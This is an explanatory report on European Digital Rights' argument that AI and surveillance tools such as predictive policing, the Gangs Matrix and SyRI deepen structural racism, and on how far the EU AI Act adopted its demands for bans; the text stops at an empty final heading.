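# European Digital Rights (EDRi) on structural racism, technology and AI harms

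## How did racism become a digital rights issue for EDRi?

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of organisations that defend human rights where digital technology affects them. Its office is in Brussels, close to the institutions that write EU law, and in mid-2020 it had 44 member organisations across Europe. That year EDRi began to argue that artificial intelligence and surveillance technology harm racialised communities first and most, and that EU law should ban some uses of AI. Anti-racist organisations had already argued much of this, and Sarah Chander, who came to EDRi from one of them, helped bring their arguments to the network.

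Structural racism, in this argument, means racial disadvantage that laws, institutions and practices produce through their normal operation, whether or not anyone intends it. If a police force sends most of its patrols to poor districts where many migrants live, it will stop more migrants than if it spread its patrols evenly, even if no officer is hostile to them. Racialised communities are groups that a society treats as racially different and disadvantages as a result. EDRi's examples include Black, Brown and Roma people and many migrants. A red line is a use of AI that the law should ban outright rather than allow with safeguards.

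### A network built around privacy

Ten non-profit organisations from seven countries founded EDRi in Berlin in June 2002, as they realised how much internet policy depended on European lawmaking. Its early campaigns opposed laws that make telecoms companies store data about their customers' communications, as well as the collection of air passengers' records. EDRi also joined the campaign against ACTA, an international copyright enforcement treaty that the European Parliament rejected in 2012, and pushed for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Another long-standing cause was net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

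Everyone has the same digital rights. A data retention law covers every phone customer, so an advocate can oppose it without asking whether race affects which customers the police are likely to look up.

The Digital Freedom Fund works in the same field, but its role is to finance litigation. Its *DFF Annual Report 2024* describes the cases as strategic, meaning that they should change practice well beyond the courtroom. The fund's director in 2020 was the lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow, who was involved in several of that year's events.

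### Chander and "data racism"

Before EDRi, Chander worked in advocacy at the European Network Against Racism (ENAR). Her subjects there included anti-discrimination law, racial profiling and police brutality, according to a biography from the research institute Data & Society. In 2019 ENAR published *Data-driven policing: the hardwiring of discriminatory policing practices across Europe*, a report by Patrick Williams and Eric Kind that surveyed the data-based techniques European police forces were using and their potential to discriminate. EDRi cited the report in its 2020 papers.

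Chander drew on that report in *Data racism*, an early 2020 essay from the European Network Against Racism. Some of the technology it describes is old, such as the automated number plate recognition that police have used to track Roma and Traveller communities. Chander concluded that new tools were worsening an existing pattern in which police watch and stop racialised people too much and protect them too little.

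The essay devotes the most space to predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. ProKid, a Dutch system, tries to predict how likely children under 12 are to become offenders. Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System makes predictions about places, using crime statistics and socio-economic data. Chander wrote that such systems overwhelmingly pick out Black and Brown men and boys, or the poor districts where Black and Brown people live. She gave no figures, but the UN report discussed below includes some for a British database.

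Chander called this whole pattern "data racism". The term covers technologies that "either primarily target or disproportionately impact migrants and people of colour", so a technology can qualify without any intent to discriminate. Chander acknowledged that profiling and surveillance of racial groups are much older than computers, but she thought the appearance of neutrality was new. She drew here on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who writes of "coded bias and imagined objectivity". A decision is harder to challenge as racist when it looks like the output of a calculation than when an official makes it.

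Chander, writing for anti-racist campaigners, asked them to take up data security and form ties with privacy groups and their lawyers. One of her examples shows why this might help. Dutch campaigners had just won a privacy case that stopped SyRI, a government system for predicting benefit fraud that the authorities used mainly in low-income areas with many migrant residents. The court found that SyRI breached the human right to private life, and Chander reported that the court also saw possible discrimination by income and migrant status.

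The essay also contains an early version of the demand for red lines. At a conference on algorithmic fairness that year, Jansen Reventlow had said that a lawsuit over automated decisions can either seek to make the system fair, accountable and transparent, or challenge whether AI should be used for that purpose at all. Chander thought the debate was skipping the question of whether to use AI, and proposed discrimination as a red line.

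That proposal is hard to apply because discrimination is a result, which somebody has to prove for each system. EU law already forbade racial discrimination in areas such as employment, education and housing, but the main directive, the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, does not list policing, where most of Chander's examples come from. A ban on a named use, such as predictive policing, is easier to apply because a court only has to recognise the use. Most of EDRi's later demands were for bans of this kind.

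### The events of 2020

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on artificial intelligence, the first step towards the AI Act. The White Paper acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but Chander later judged that it made no bold promise to prohibit discriminatory systems. On 4 June EDRi published its own paper on AI and asked for outright bans on some uses.

On 25 May a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and the protests that followed spread to Europe. The protests gave EDRi's argument an audience but cannot have been its source, because EDRi's paper came out only ten days after the murder, and ENAR's report and Chander's essay are older still. On 17 June the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament, "We need to talk about racism. And we need to act." The Commission then promised an anti-racism action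 plan for September. Also in June, its vice-president Margrethe Vestager warned that predictive policing might target immigrants and certain ethnic groups.

*Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (Achiume, 2020) is a United Nations report dated 18 June. E. Tendayi Achiume wrote it as UN Special Rapporteur on racism, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. She distinguished intentional discrimination from discrimination that shows only in its effects, and added that the two can combine into structures that shut a group out of many rights at once. Her example of a system aimed openly at an ethnic group was China's biometric surveillance of the Uighurs. For unintended effects, she described an American health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs as a proxy for their medical needs. The algorithm did not use race as an input, yet it gave Black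 patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

Achiume gave the kind of figures on policing that Chander's essay lacked. Black people made up 78 per cent of those listed in the Gangs Violence Matrix, a British police database of supposed gang members. By the police's own figures, they made up 27 per cent of those responsible for serious youth violence. Some of the people listed said officers had stopped and searched them 200 times or more.

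Achiume also cited a 2019 review of 189 facial recognition algorithms, many of which were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. Her argument did not depend on these error rates, which can fall as the technology improves. She wrote that better modelling would not "cure" inequality, because the problem is fundamentally political, social and economic.

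Achiume's recommendations start from the international convention against racial discrimination, which covers any distinction with the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's rights. States should therefore act on unintended harm as well. She wanted a mandatory assessment of a system's effect on racial equality before a public authority adopts it, and she wanted representatives of the affected groups to take part in design. Public bodies should use only systems that outsiders can audit. Companies should answer to binding law, since they set aside ethical guidelines that conflict with profit. Victims should have remedies that include compensation.

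Achiume was more cautious about bans than some of her readers. She wrote that preventing discrimination "may require outright bans" until the risk has been sufficiently reduced, and she praised San Francisco for stopping its own agencies from using facial recognition. That September, in the op-ed *Technology has codified structural racism*, Chander (2020) told EU readers that Achiume, the Special Rapporteur, had recommended prohibiting technologies with a racially discriminatory impact. That is stronger than what Achiume wrote, since she treated a ban as one possible measure and a temporary one.

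The stronger version is closer to what campaigners asked for when they welcomed the report. The *Joint civil society statement* (2020), issued on 15 July by Access Now, the AI Now Institute, Amnesty International, the Digital Freedom Fund and others, called for outright bans on technologies with significant racially discriminatory impacts, including facial recognition and predictive analytics. It added that some technologies may always affect some racial groups more than others, however accurate they become. If so, it makes little sense to ban those technologies only until engineers fix the problem.

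Achiume urged states to gather statistics broken down by race and ethnicity, because nobody can show an unequal effect without them, and she criticised EU countries that forbid it. The signatories agreed that such data is necessary but warned that those who hold data on marginalised people too often use it to target them further. They asked for standards on consent and on who controls the data. I expect this to remain a source of tension between the two movements, because anti-racist groups need the records to prove their case, while privacy groups have argued for decades that it is safest to keep no records.

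In *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of Racial Discrimination Exacerbated by Technology*, Jansen Reventlow (2020) wrote that her own field, digital rights, was too embedded in the power structures behind these practices to fight them adequately. She added that the Digital Freedom Fund and EDRi had begun a "decolonising process" to examine the problem. EDRi also published a briefing on structural racism and technology that July.

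By September Chander was a senior policy adviser at EDRi. Her op-ed appeared a week before the action plan and addressed the Commission directly. She could point to some recent successes. Two British organisations, Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, had sued the UK Home Office and forced it to abandon an algorithm for sorting visa applications. IBM and Microsoft had offered to pause their work with police on facial recognition. Chander asked the EU to go further and ban the most harmful uses by law.

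### The Commission's plan and its successor

The European Commission published its anti-racism action plan for 2020 to 2025, *A Union of equality* (2020), on 18 September 2020. The plan opens with von der Leyen's words from June. At the launch, the equality commissioner Helena Dalli acknowledged that racism "is not only perpetrated by individuals but is also structural", as EU Reporter recorded.

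The plan's passage on new technologies is narrower than that. In *Union of equality* (2020), the European Commission says that algorithms can perpetuate racial bias if their training data does not reflect the diversity of EU society. It gives the example of facial recognition that misclassifies women and people from ethnic minorities. In a factsheet, *EU Anti-Racism Action Plan 2020-2025*, the Commission promised that the coming AI law would address "the risk of bias and discrimination".

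This view treats the problem as a fault in the data that more representative data would fix. Chander's objection applies even to systems without that fault. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*, given for EDRi's 20th anniversary, she said there could be no "trustworthy" predictive policing, because a system that worked perfectly would only be a more efficient instrument of discrimination and control. The Commission had accepted the idea of structural racism in general, but it still described the problem with AI as a technical defect.

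The plan also led Chander to co-found the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, an advocacy group led by people of colour. According to its *Community Agreement* (2021), the group's objective was to influence how the EU carried out the plan, with the affected communities included. For some years she did this work alongside her job at EDRi, where she led on the AI Act and coordinated a coalition of about 150 organisations.

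Chander left EDRi in the first half of 2024. On 31 January she was still writing for EDRi, as a co-author of its *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024). By June, her entry in an Amsterdam conference programme, *Sarah Chander*, gave her affiliation as Equinox. According to her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, she now directs the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice and co-leads #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition against the use of surveillance technology on migrants.

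A strategy for 2026 to 2030 succeeded the action plan on 20 January 2026. The European Commission's *Union of Equality* (2026) credits the first plan with leading 14 member states to adopt their own anti-racism plans. It also reports that 61 per cent of Europeans in 2023 thought discrimination based on skin colour was widespread in their country, up two points from 2019.

Its first chapter is about structural racism, though the EU still has no agreed definition of the term, and the Commission offers to help member states develop one. The Commission starts by describing racism as a belief that race or origin justifies contempt for people, and calls it structural when it accumulates over a lifetime and creates barriers. EDRi starts from institutions, and its use of the term doesn't require anyone to feel contempt. The difference matters for software because software has no beliefs, so a definition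 that depends on contempt fits a risk score much less well than it fits a hostile landlord.

The strategy turns to existing anti-discrimination law to address AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to strengthen application of law* describes a report planned for 2026 on how the Racial Equality Directive is working, which will examine for the first time how the law applies to algorithmic discrimination. Ana Carla Pereira, a Commission official, told the European Parliament that many people suffer discrimination without being able to take legal action, according to Agence Europe's *At European Parliament, Ana Carla Pereira recalls economic cost of racism*. Achiume had given one reason in 2020: people harmed by a system can rarely gather the proof a court requires when nobody outside can see how it reaches its decisions.

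## How does technology produce racial harm, in EDRi's account?

EDRi's fullest account is *Structural Racism, Digital Rights and Technology*, a July 2020 briefing that Chander wrote with Petra Molnar, a researcher on migration technology. The briefing covers policing, advertising, migration, hiring and welfare. The same few mechanisms recur in each area, and policing illustrates most of them.

### Records, proxies and patrols

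Predictive policing software learns from police records, which contain only the offences that police found or somebody reported. If police have watched one community more closely than others, they will have recorded more of its offences, and the software will rate it as a higher risk. EDRi noted that the software also forecasts a narrow range of crimes, mainly petty crimes and those that come from poverty.

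Removing race from the data does not prevent this. Where people of different backgrounds live in different areas, a seemingly neutral postal code works as a proxy for race. Similarly, hiring software that models the "ideal candidate" on past successful employees will tend to repeat whatever preferences shaped the earlier hiring.

An invented example shows how the policing problem sustains itself. Two districts each have 100 offences every year. Most residents of the second district belong to a racialised community, and police send three times as many patrols there, so they detect 30 offences in that district and 10 in the first. A program that doesn't use race as an input then divides the next year's 40 patrols in proportion to recorded crime, sending 10 to the first district and 30 to the second. If each patrol detects one offence, police again record 10 and 30, and the program repeats the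 split the year after.

The program would even pass an ordinary accuracy test, since police recorded the 10 and 30 offences it forecast. Discovering that the true figures are equal would require a source that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey asking residents about crimes they have suffered.

The loop is weaker for crimes that victims usually report, so the example fits drug possession much better than murder. And if the second district really had three times as much crime, the same split of patrols would match it. Nobody can distinguish these two situations from police records alone.

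### Why the harm is hard to challenge

Chander and Molnar wrote that the software lends "false objectivity" to racial profiling. The briefing also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which makes human review less effective than people might expect. In EDRi's *Down with (discriminating) systems* (2020), Chander wrote that such tools codify the idea that "if you are of a certain race, you are suspicious".

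People can contest a score only if they know that it exists and how the system arrived at it. EDRi described police databases of suspicious individuals as highly opaque. It added that undocumented migrants generally cannot use data protection rights, and that some avoid essential services because they fear their data will reach immigration officers.

Governments also choose where to use these tools. The briefing's examples include trials of AI lie detection at European borders, iris scans for distributing resources in refugee camps and voice analysis to catch cheating in English tests. Even a tool that works equally well on everyone burdens one group more if it is used only on that group.

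Some of the harm is collective, meaning that it affects a whole community or area. In the invented example, all 30 people whom police catch in the second district committed an offence, so none of them can easily claim that the program wronged them. But an offender there is three times as likely to be caught as one in the first district, and residents who have done nothing also meet the police more often. Chander stressed that some of these encounters turn violent or deadly. A law that relies on individual complaints may never address this kind of harm.

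Discrimination law also has a list of protected grounds. EDRi pointed out that financial status is not among them, so the law may not cover a credit score that shuts out poor people. In the briefing, EDRi asked the Commission to explore extending the Racial Equality Directive to policing, and to go further by banning some uses of technology.

### The Gangs Matrix

Of the databases Chander named, London's Gangs Violence Matrix has the longest public record. The Metropolitan Police used it to score people they believed were gang members, based on violence and weapons offences and police intelligence, and then graded each person red, amber or green. The list also included people the police thought were likely to become victims.

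Ffrench and Whitfield (2024), in *Escaping the Matrix*, called the database "nothing more than a spreadsheet of names". Katrina Ffrench founded UNJUST, one of the two claimants that sued over the database, so she was not a neutral observer. According to the article, police passed the information to landlords, schools and benefit offices. More than a year after their son died, one family received a letter threatening eviction unless he left his gang. When people asked whether they were listed, police would neither confirm nor deny it, so the opacity came from policy rather than complicated software.

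The high share of Black people that Achiume reported does not prove bias if Black Londoners are also more involved in gang violence. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) examined this in 2018, and its 2021 update, *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix*, reported that young Black males were over-represented even relative to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims. That finding supports EDRi's account, but the same review called the Matrix a necessary tool and found that offending and victimisation fell among the people on it.

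A group of 7,000 people received increasing numbers of convictions and cautions before police added them to the Matrix, sharply fewer afterwards, and fewer still after police removed them. The Metropolitan Police took this drop as proof that the Matrix saved lives. It is weak evidence, because police tend to add people when their offending is at its height, and many would have offended less afterwards anyway. Without a comparison group of similar people who were never listed, nobody can say how much of the drop the Matrix caused.

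The UK's data protection regulator found breaches in 2018, and by February 2020 it was satisfied that the police had fixed them. In November 2022, days before a court hearing, the police settled with UNJUST and the musician Awate Suleiman. Ffrench and Whitfield record that the police conceded the Matrix had breached the right to private life but still refused to admit racial discrimination. The police also removed more than 1,100 people, nearly two thirds of the list, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* (2022).

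Police stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people on various offences. Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024) predicted that the new tool would produce the same racial discrimination. Ffrench and Whitfield report that three months later 67 per cent of the people on the new list were Black, down from around 79 per cent on the Matrix. The two lists have different entry criteria, though, so the drop does not show that the redesign removed any bias.

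The new tool is still in use. The Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) show 1,632 people on the list on 3 July 2026, with 770 added and 710 removed since March, so people evidently don't always stay on it for years.

Two other figures show why the dispute persists. The Mayor of London (2026) reported that police were 3.4 times more likely to stop and search Black Londoners, which could bias police records. But the Metropolitan Police's *Record stop and search find rate helps Met remove thousands of weapons* (2026) estimates that Black males under 25 were 9.1 times more likely to be murdered than their white counterparts. Murder figures hardly depend on where police patrol, so the feedback loop cannot explain that gap. Some of the difference in exposure to violence is real, and a tool aimed at serious violence would produce an unequal list even from sound data.

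### SyRI and the systems with less evidence

The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI on 5 February 2020, though the briefing dates the judgment to 2019. SyRI could link 17 categories of data from different public bodies. It gave people points for warning signs and flagged those who passed a threshold. One published example of a warning sign was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time.

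The government kept the full list of warning signs secret, arguing that citizens would otherwise adjust their behaviour. The court therefore could not check how SyRI worked, and people could not defend themselves against a risk report that might be kept in a register for two years without their knowledge. The court held that the law behind SyRI lacked the transparency and safeguards that the right to private life requires, and that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

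The Hague District Court's ruling on discrimination went less far than campaigners wanted. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, but it saw a risk that the system would make biased links to low income or an immigration background. It said the secrecy around SyRI made it impossible to tell whether the safeguards were enough. It also confirmed that authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", but said this was not necessarily unlawful. It accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves.

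The ruling strongly supports EDRi's point about opacity but only partly supports its point about race. Campaigners won both the SyRI and the Matrix cases on privacy grounds. That fits EDRi's complaint that discrimination law misses much of the harm, but it also means neither case established racial discrimination in law.

The evidence on the remaining systems is thinner. Chander's September articles name ProKid and the Crime Anticipation System, the Dutch tools from her earlier essay, but again give no figures on whom they select or how often they are wrong. The articles show that police use such tools, but not that the feedback loop operates in them. The UK visa tool graded applications red, amber or green partly by nationality, so it needed no proxy. The Home Office dropped it in August 2020, before a court could rule.

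A more recent report from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also supports the general claim. The report, which drew on interviews from late 2024 and early 2025, concludes from empirical research that algorithmic bias worsens existing inequalities as well as reflecting them, and lists policing among the areas affected. The finding concerns automated decisions in general, so it cannot replace a study of the Dutch systems.

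### Why EDRi rejects debiasing as the main remedy

Debiasing means making technical changes to data or models to reduce unequal results between groups. EDRi commissioned a report on it from two computer scientists at Delft University of Technology, though the report is not an official EDRi position. In *Beyond Debiasing*, Balayn and Gürses (2021) found that EU policy documents treated clean training data as a guarantee of fair systems. But bias can also enter through the model itself, or when somebody later adapts the model to a different task.

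They also pointed out that, mathematically, one model cannot meet several definitions of fairness at once. In another invented example, a program predicts who will be arrested again. In group A, 10 out of 100 people are arrested again, and in group B, 30 out of 100 are. The program flags 20 people in A and 60 in B. In both groups, it catches everyone who is later arrested, and half of the people it flags are arrested again. By those two measures it treats the groups equally, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 90 people in A who are not arrested again (about 11 per cent) and 30 of the 70 in B (about 43 per cent).

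As long as the arrest rates differ and the program makes mistakes, an engineer who equalises the last figure has to make one of the others unequal. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and Balayn and Gürses objected that debiasing leaves this political decision to the companies that sell the systems. None of these adjustments corrects the arrest figures. If group B has more arrests because police patrol it more, a program can meet the chosen fairness measure and still reproduce the uneven patrolling.

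In her foreword to the report, Chander wrote that some harms come from flawed data or design, but that most come from the way AI operates within existing discrimination. The World Economic Forum (2021) quoted an EDRi statement that the problem is also in "the systems in which we live".

The tension over ethnic data also arises in debiasing, since a company cannot check whether its system treats Roma people worse unless it knows or guesses who is Roma. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice, and they must delete the data afterwards. Balayn and Gürses, writing about the 2021 draft, wanted strict limits on this access and warned against increasing surveillance of minorities in the name of debiasing.

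Their concern has a precedent. In *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, Gangadharan and Niklas (2019) recorded an account of local Swedish police who built a register of Roma people that grew to cover the whole country. The Act's conditions are a reasonable compromise in principle, but they depend on regulators being able to check what a company does with the data.

Deman (2026) reaches a conclusion close to EDRi's through legal analysis. Deman describes the Act as a product-safety law that treats bias as a technical fault, and says that whether a system unlawfully discriminates still depends on the older non-discrimination laws.

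### The case for fixing the systems

Defenders of these technologies can accept much of this and still oppose bans. Better engineering reduces some measured bias, such as facial recognition's higher error rates for Black faces. Balayn and Gürses themselves accepted debiasing for the narrow applications it suits.

Human decisions are biased too, as the stop and search figures suggest. An auditor can run a program on thousands of cases and count its errors by group, which nobody can do with an officer's hunch. If a ban sends the decision back to the officer, the result may be just as unequal and harder to measure. But this argument only works if outsiders can inspect the program, and in the SyRI case even the judges could not.

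Bans may also give up benefits. The Dutch government put social security fraud alone at €153 million, a figure the claimants did not contest. In London, the people most at risk of murder have the most to gain from a tool that prevented it. But the size of a problem is not evidence that a particular tool reduces it. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, and the court ruled that the government did not have to prove effectiveness in advance.

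### Objections that would survive an accurate system

Some of EDRi's objections are to mistakes, such as the eviction letter to a dead man's family or a false accusation of cheating in a language test. Better data and stricter checks can prevent many of these.

The patrol example is harder to classify because the program is accurate about recorded crime but wrong about the crime that actually occurs. Surveys of victims could correct it for burglary, but would help much less with drug possession, where there is usually no victim to survey.

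Suppose that the second district really does have three times as many offences, because its residents are poorer. An accurate program would send three times as many patrols. EDRi would still object, since innocent residents would be stopped more often because of their neighbours, and the state would be responding to poverty with policing. EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?* says that some systems should not be used "regardless of technical performance". An accuracy test cannot settle this objection, because it concerns what the police should do. A counterargument is that the same residents may suffer most of the crime, and Chander herself had complained that police protect racialised people too little.

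An objection to policing applies whether or not the police use software. A commander with a paper map and the same records could send 30 patrols to the second district and 10 to the first, and a ban on predictive software would not stop that. Gangadharan and Niklas raised the general problem a year before EDRi's briefing. They interviewed 30 people from 28 European civil society organisations between August 2017 and March 2018, and argued that technology is one technique of discrimination among many.

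Most groups working with Roma, migrants or poor people treated data systems as a small part of a larger problem. Digital rights groups talked about privacy for "everyone", and one interviewee said, "we don't feel that we have a mandate to speak out against racism." EDRi's 2020 papers departed from that position by naming the groups that surveillance affects most. They still focused on technology, which is natural for a digital rights network but makes it easy to blame software for harm that older institutions would cause anyway.

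EDRi argues that AI makes discrimination that people already practise more widespread and harder to scrutinise. SyRI supports this, since no caseworker could have compared 17 categories of data across whole neighbourhoods by hand. The Matrix supports it much less, because police did most of the damage by routinely sharing a spreadsheet. Gangadharan and Niklas warned that a fairer algorithm for distributing benefits may not save a shrinking welfare state, though they did not conclude that technical safeguards are useless, and their interviewees valued data protection law.

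## How did the argument shape EDRi's AI demands, and what did EU law adopt?

EDRi made most of its AI demands shortly before its briefing on racism. *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Chander, 2020), its 4 June 2020 reply to the Commission's White Paper, listed seven uses of AI that the EU should ban. The July briefing repeated five of them: predictive policing, indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces, AI at borders, AI that decides who gets essential public services, and systems that claim to detect emotions or traits such as race when people use those services. It left out autonomous weapons and general scoring of citizens.

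EDRi changed the wording of two demands between June and July. In June, the demand about public services covered only AI that "solely" determines access, so a welfare office could have kept its software by having an official sign each decision, even if the official always accepted the software's result. In July, EDRi dropped "solely" and added that superficial steps to keep a "human in the loop" would not be enough. The June demand about borders gave undocumented migrants as its example of a group on whom governments test AI. The July version added asylum seekers, refugees and people on the move, a term for migrants whatever their legal status.

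EDRi's list of demands existed a month before the briefing, so the briefing cannot have produced it. EDRi may seem to have given its old demands a new justification, which is roughly true of its demand for a ban on biometric surveillance. It had already called for that ban in May 2020, when discrimination was only one of its grounds, alongside privacy, free assembly and the presumption of innocence.

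The June paper already described predictive policing as a collective harm and cited ENAR's 2019 report, and EDRi reused much of that passage in July. Chander, the lead author, had published *Data racism* a few months before. The argument about racism was therefore part of the case for the bans before EDRi wrote a briefing on the subject. The documents don't show whether EDRi would have asked for the same bans without it. Chander thanked ten organisations by name for their help with the June paper, none of them an anti-racist group.

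### A wider coalition and some softer wording

EDRi held two online workshops on 7 and 10 December 2020. *Digital Dignity Workshops to explore intersection of rights, justice & AI* advertised them as a first step towards a coalition against digital discrimination. More than 25 human rights and social justice groups joined the resulting Digital Dignity Coalition. On the coalition's advice, EDRi asked the Commission to include gender identity as a protected characteristic in the AI Act, according to *Building a coalition for Digital Dignity*.

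On 12 January 2021, EDRi and 61 other organisations wrote to the Commission to demand red lines on AI. EDRi's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* (2021) lists the signatories, including ENAR, two Roma organisations, the Greek Forum of Migrants, the European Disability Forum and PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants. The Central Council of German Sinti and Roma signed later.

The letter, EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), called for a ban on predictive policing and on biometric mass surveillance, meaning indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted processing of faces, voices or other bodily data in public spaces. On migration, it asked for "a ban or moratorium" until an independent assessment of whether the technology complied with human rights standards. That wording implies that some border systems might pass, which the June list had not allowed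 for. For AI in welfare, the letter asked the EU only to "legally restrict" harmful uses. The demands may have changed because all 62 signatories had to accept the wording.

The Commission's draft AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by risk. "High-risk" uses would be legal if companies and authorities met certain duties. Article 5 banned a shorter list of uses outright: some manipulative systems, social scoring by public authorities and live facial recognition by police, but not predictive policing or emotion recognition. Chander told the Green European Journal that the facial recognition rule was a ban "in wording", but that its exceptions were too wide for many campaigners.

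In November 2021 EDRi and nine other organisations drafted a joint statement with detailed amendments. Statewatch's *Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* lists 115 signatories on the day of publication, as does the numbered list in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, but the count in the statement is 114.

| Use of AI | June 2020 paper | January 2021 letter | November 2021 statement |
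|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban | Ban, including risk assessments by criminal justice authorities |
| Biometric surveillance in public | Ban if indiscriminate | Ban if indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted | Ban on remote identification by anyone, live or from recordings |
| Borders and migration | Ban | Ban or moratorium until assessed | Ban on profiling that restricts asylum rights or makes procedures unfair |
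| Access to public services | Ban if AI alone decides | Legal restrictions | Wider ban on social scoring |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in essential services | No separate demand | Ban |

The coalition expanded its demands on biometrics and emotion recognition but narrowed its demand on migration. By November it wanted to ban immigration profiling only where the profiling had certain harmful effects, and it asked for migration forecasting software to be classified as high-risk rather than banned.

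### Protect Not Surveil

A working group on AI and migration inside the wider coalition became a separate campaign, #ProtectNotSurveil. EDRi, Access Now, PICUM and the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice steered it. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Caterina Rodelli of Access Now recalled that one reason for organising separately was that some people in the digital rights field had claimed that "migration is not a digital rights issue".

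Chander and Smith (2023), in *As AI Act vote nears*, called the Act one of the first technology laws to address structural racism meaningfully, but argued that it failed migrants. They noted that police in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden can fingerprint people in the street to check their immigration status. Because authorities often treat skin colour as a proxy for that status, they expected such tools to lead to more stops of racialised people, including citizens.

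By 2023, the campaign wanted the Act to ban both discriminatory profiling in migration procedures and forecasts used for pushbacks, in which border forces turn people back without letting them claim asylum. It asked only that handheld devices that scan faces or fingerprints be classed as high-risk. Its demand on forecasting again went further than the November statement, but it still did not ask for a ban on all AI at the border.

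### What governments wanted

The European Parliament adopted much of this programme in 2023. Its version of the AI Act banned emotion recognition at work, in education, by police and at borders, according to Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act*. Alyna Smith of PICUM said Parliament's position reflected many of the migration coalition's demands. Parliament then had to agree a final text with member states' governments.

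*All eyes on EU* (Chander, 2023) reported that some governments defended police use of these technologies as a way to fight crime and find missing children. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European artificial intelligence regulation* used internal documents to show how governments had lobbied for exceptions covering public spaces, border areas and predictive policing. According to the Act's preamble, national security is exempt because the EU treaties leave it to each member state. Campaigners replied that the treaties do not justify a blanket exemption and that governments should have to defend each use.

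The governments' best example is the missing child. The January 2021 letter contains an answer: a camera looking for one face has to process every face that passes, so a narrow purpose does not reduce the number of people scanned. Whether a rare rescue justifies scanning everyone depends partly on how often the technology finds anyone. Chander asked whether more surveillance means more safety but offered no evidence either way.

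### Predictive policing

EDRi wanted to ban forecasts of where crimes will happen and of who will commit them. The Act bans only some forecasts of who will commit crimes. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, prohibits AI that predicts the risk of a person committing an offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

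This wording does not cover place-based tools such as Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System, or the patrol program in the earlier example. A tool that scores people on their police records is harder to classify, because a court would have to decide whether a past offence is a verifiable fact linked to a crime or merely part of a profile.

The word "solely" also reappears in the Act, where it describes the information behind a prediction rather than decisions made without a human, as it did in June 2020. The weakness is still similar, because a police force may be able to avoid the ban by adding another kind of evidence to the profile.

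Daniel Leufer of Access Now wrote in December 2023 that a leaked version was "so vague it wouldn't ban any existing system", according to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*. The Commission's later guidelines set what the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, calls a high threshold, and predictions about individuals that fall below it count as high-risk.

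### Biometrics and emotion recognition

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The coalition wanted to ban everyone from using it, whether live or on recordings. The Act's ban applies only to live identification in public spaces for law enforcement, as *EU AI Act prohibited practices* sets out.

Even there, police may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need a national law that allows it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a court or independent authority. Searching recorded footage is a high-risk use.

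EDRi contributed to a joint assessment, Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). The contributors objected that police might be able to search recordings on suspicion of any crime. They also warned that the exceptions would help to legalise some live facial recognition for the first time in the EU. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) called the bans "disappointingly full of holes" but saw some opportunities in them. One is that police cannot use the exceptions unless their country passes a law allowing them.

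Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups by their bodily data. The coalition wanted to ban it for all protected characteristics and for gender identity. As worded in Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI practices* (2023), the ban covers systems that use such data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not list gender identity, which the Digital Dignity Coalition had raised.

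The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement". It is unclear how much police work that last phrase exempts. The joint verdict describes this ban as limited to workplaces and schools, but the legal text has no such limit.

The AI Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons. The coalition had asked for a complete ban, and Parliament had wanted the ban to cover policing and borders too. A border agency may therefore still use an AI lie detector, one of EDRi's standard examples since 2020, if it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

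### Migration and borders

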